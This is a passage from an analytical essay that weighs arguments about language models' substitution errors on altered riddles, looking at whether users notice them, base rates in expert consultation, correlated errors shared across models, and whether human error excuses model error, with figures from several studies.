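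In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest why this problem persists. They argue that existing tests concentrate on abilities models have already mastered and largely neglect others, including cognitive flexibility and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They think training lacks a good signal for these neglected abilities because the abilities are hard to infer from behaviour.

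Arithmetic supports the premise. If 10 of the 500 questions on a test are not what they seem, a model that always uses the familiar method can still score 98%. A defender can reply that if the test resembles real use, users will also get 98% accuracy. The score is then an accurate average, but it doesn't show that all ten errors are of the same kind. Matched pairs can show this, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring a model's whole profile of strengths and weaknesses. The premise is therefore a criticism of how people usually test models, and better tests could address it.

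Mitchell's essay also relies on a weak example, Apple's unclear question about the five small kiwis. The altered riddles and the round-table problem illustrate the point better.

Mitchell accepts that the reasons behind an answer do not always matter. She told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, uses statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work.

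### Whether users notice

A substitution is hard to catch because the resulting answer is often plausible. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbots' answers became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

Users' habits also seem to matter. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a model's answers. Users who accepted less of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the model's claims. Those who accepted more kept returning to the model's answers. Careful reading may have protected the first group, or they may have known more about the task.

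One reply is that developers can warn users where a model is likely to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped questions from two datasets and found some sizeable groups on which a model often made mistakes. Teaching people these patterns helped them anticipate errors but did not make people and the model more accurate as a team.

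Whether users notice a mistake also depends on what they know. Anyone who walks to the car wash will soon discover the problem, but a student who receives the answer 1/12 may never find out that it is wrong. The premise is most convincing for questions that people ask because they can't answer them themselves.

### Whether people ask about the rare cases

If a doctor consults a model only about puzzling patients, misleading cases will make up more of its work than they do of the doctor's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of patients have a misleading pattern of symptoms, and that the doctor asks for help with 60% of those patients and 5% of the others. The share of misleading cases among those the model sees is

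(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

With a penalty of 0.2 units for checking, the largest acceptable penalty for a wrong answer then falls from 10 units to about 1. A policy that was sensible for patients in general would be much too risky for the patients the doctor asks about.

But many people also use models for routine work. If a hospital ran every patient's record through a model, the share would stay at 2%. The argument also depends on the doctor being able to tell which patients are unusual, but a misleading case may look ordinary. The premise is plausible for experts who ask for a second opinion, but it is based on reasoning about how they use models rather than measurements of what they ask.

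### When many users share one error

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that people can end up worse off when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative. This happens because the decision-makers' errors coincide, according to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) likewise argues that institutions sharing a model lose the benefit of having several independent decision-makers.

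If two doctors, for example, each misdiagnose 5% of patients and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.25% of patients. If both instead repeat the answer of a model that is wrong 2% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but both are now wrong about the same 2% of patients, so a second opinion no longer helps.

Using different models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by random choice. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

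The most serious reply is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, wrote with Nathanael Jo. They point out that two unrelated models will both tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

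Jo and colleagues' method has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method treated a question that all of these models got wrong as hard. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. The method can therefore miss substitution errors that all the models share. An altered riddle may be easy for people, but if every model recalls the original answer, the method will classify the riddle as difficult.

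A shared error also has one advantage, because a developer who corrects it can help every user at once. This is a good reason to look for such errors systematically, but a correction does little for people who have already relied on the wrong answer.

### When a human error excuses the model

Kilov gives the fullest version of the argument that most human expertise is also a large store of narrow patterns. He is replying to Mitchell, David Krakauer and John Krakauer, who argued in a 2025 paper that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems. In one study, more expert bridge players found it harder to adapt when researchers changed the rules. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and surgeons' years of experience did not predict their performance on a simulator for keyhole surgery. If these people are intelligent, Kilov argues, a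 machine made up of many narrow skills can be intelligent too.

This is a reasonable argument about what counts as intelligence, but it does not show that the errors are acceptable. Hospitals know that neurologists are not heart specialists and send heart patients to someone else. Users have no comparable guide to a model's weaknesses. Kilov's examples also differ from the failures Mitchell finds most puzzling. A neurologist who struggles with heart disease is working in another field, but a model can fail an easier version of a riddle it has solved.

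Some evidence suggests that models and people resort to shortcuts under similar conditions. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), several models had to do arithmetic while interpreting sentences. They relied more on plausibility and less on grammar than when the same sums were present but they didn't have to solve them. The researchers compare the models to people whose working memory is overloaded. Even if the causes are similar, that doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer.

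Human error is a good excuse for a model's error when a person would otherwise have done the job and made the same mistake at least as often. In CORE-100, the over-activation rate was 10% for the human raters and 22% for the models. Human error is therefore a good excuse for a little under half of the models' over-activation errors, and only if the models' mistakes and the humans' are equally harmful and equally easy to catch.

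Human mistakes do not excuse a model's mistakes when people and models err in opposite directions. In the riddle experiment, people often took the original riddles too literally, while models looked for tricks in the altered versions, which most people got right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI will probably continue to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways. If so, a reviewer who checks only the questions that people find hard will miss many of a model's errors.

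A person and a model that make opposite errors can also catch each other's mistakes. People got 19.5% of the altered riddles wrong and models got 49.3% wrong. If those errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 10% of the riddles (0.195 × 0.493). Someone would still have to decide who was right when they disagreed, and the person would need to answer before seeing the model's reply, since a fluent wrong answer might persuade them.
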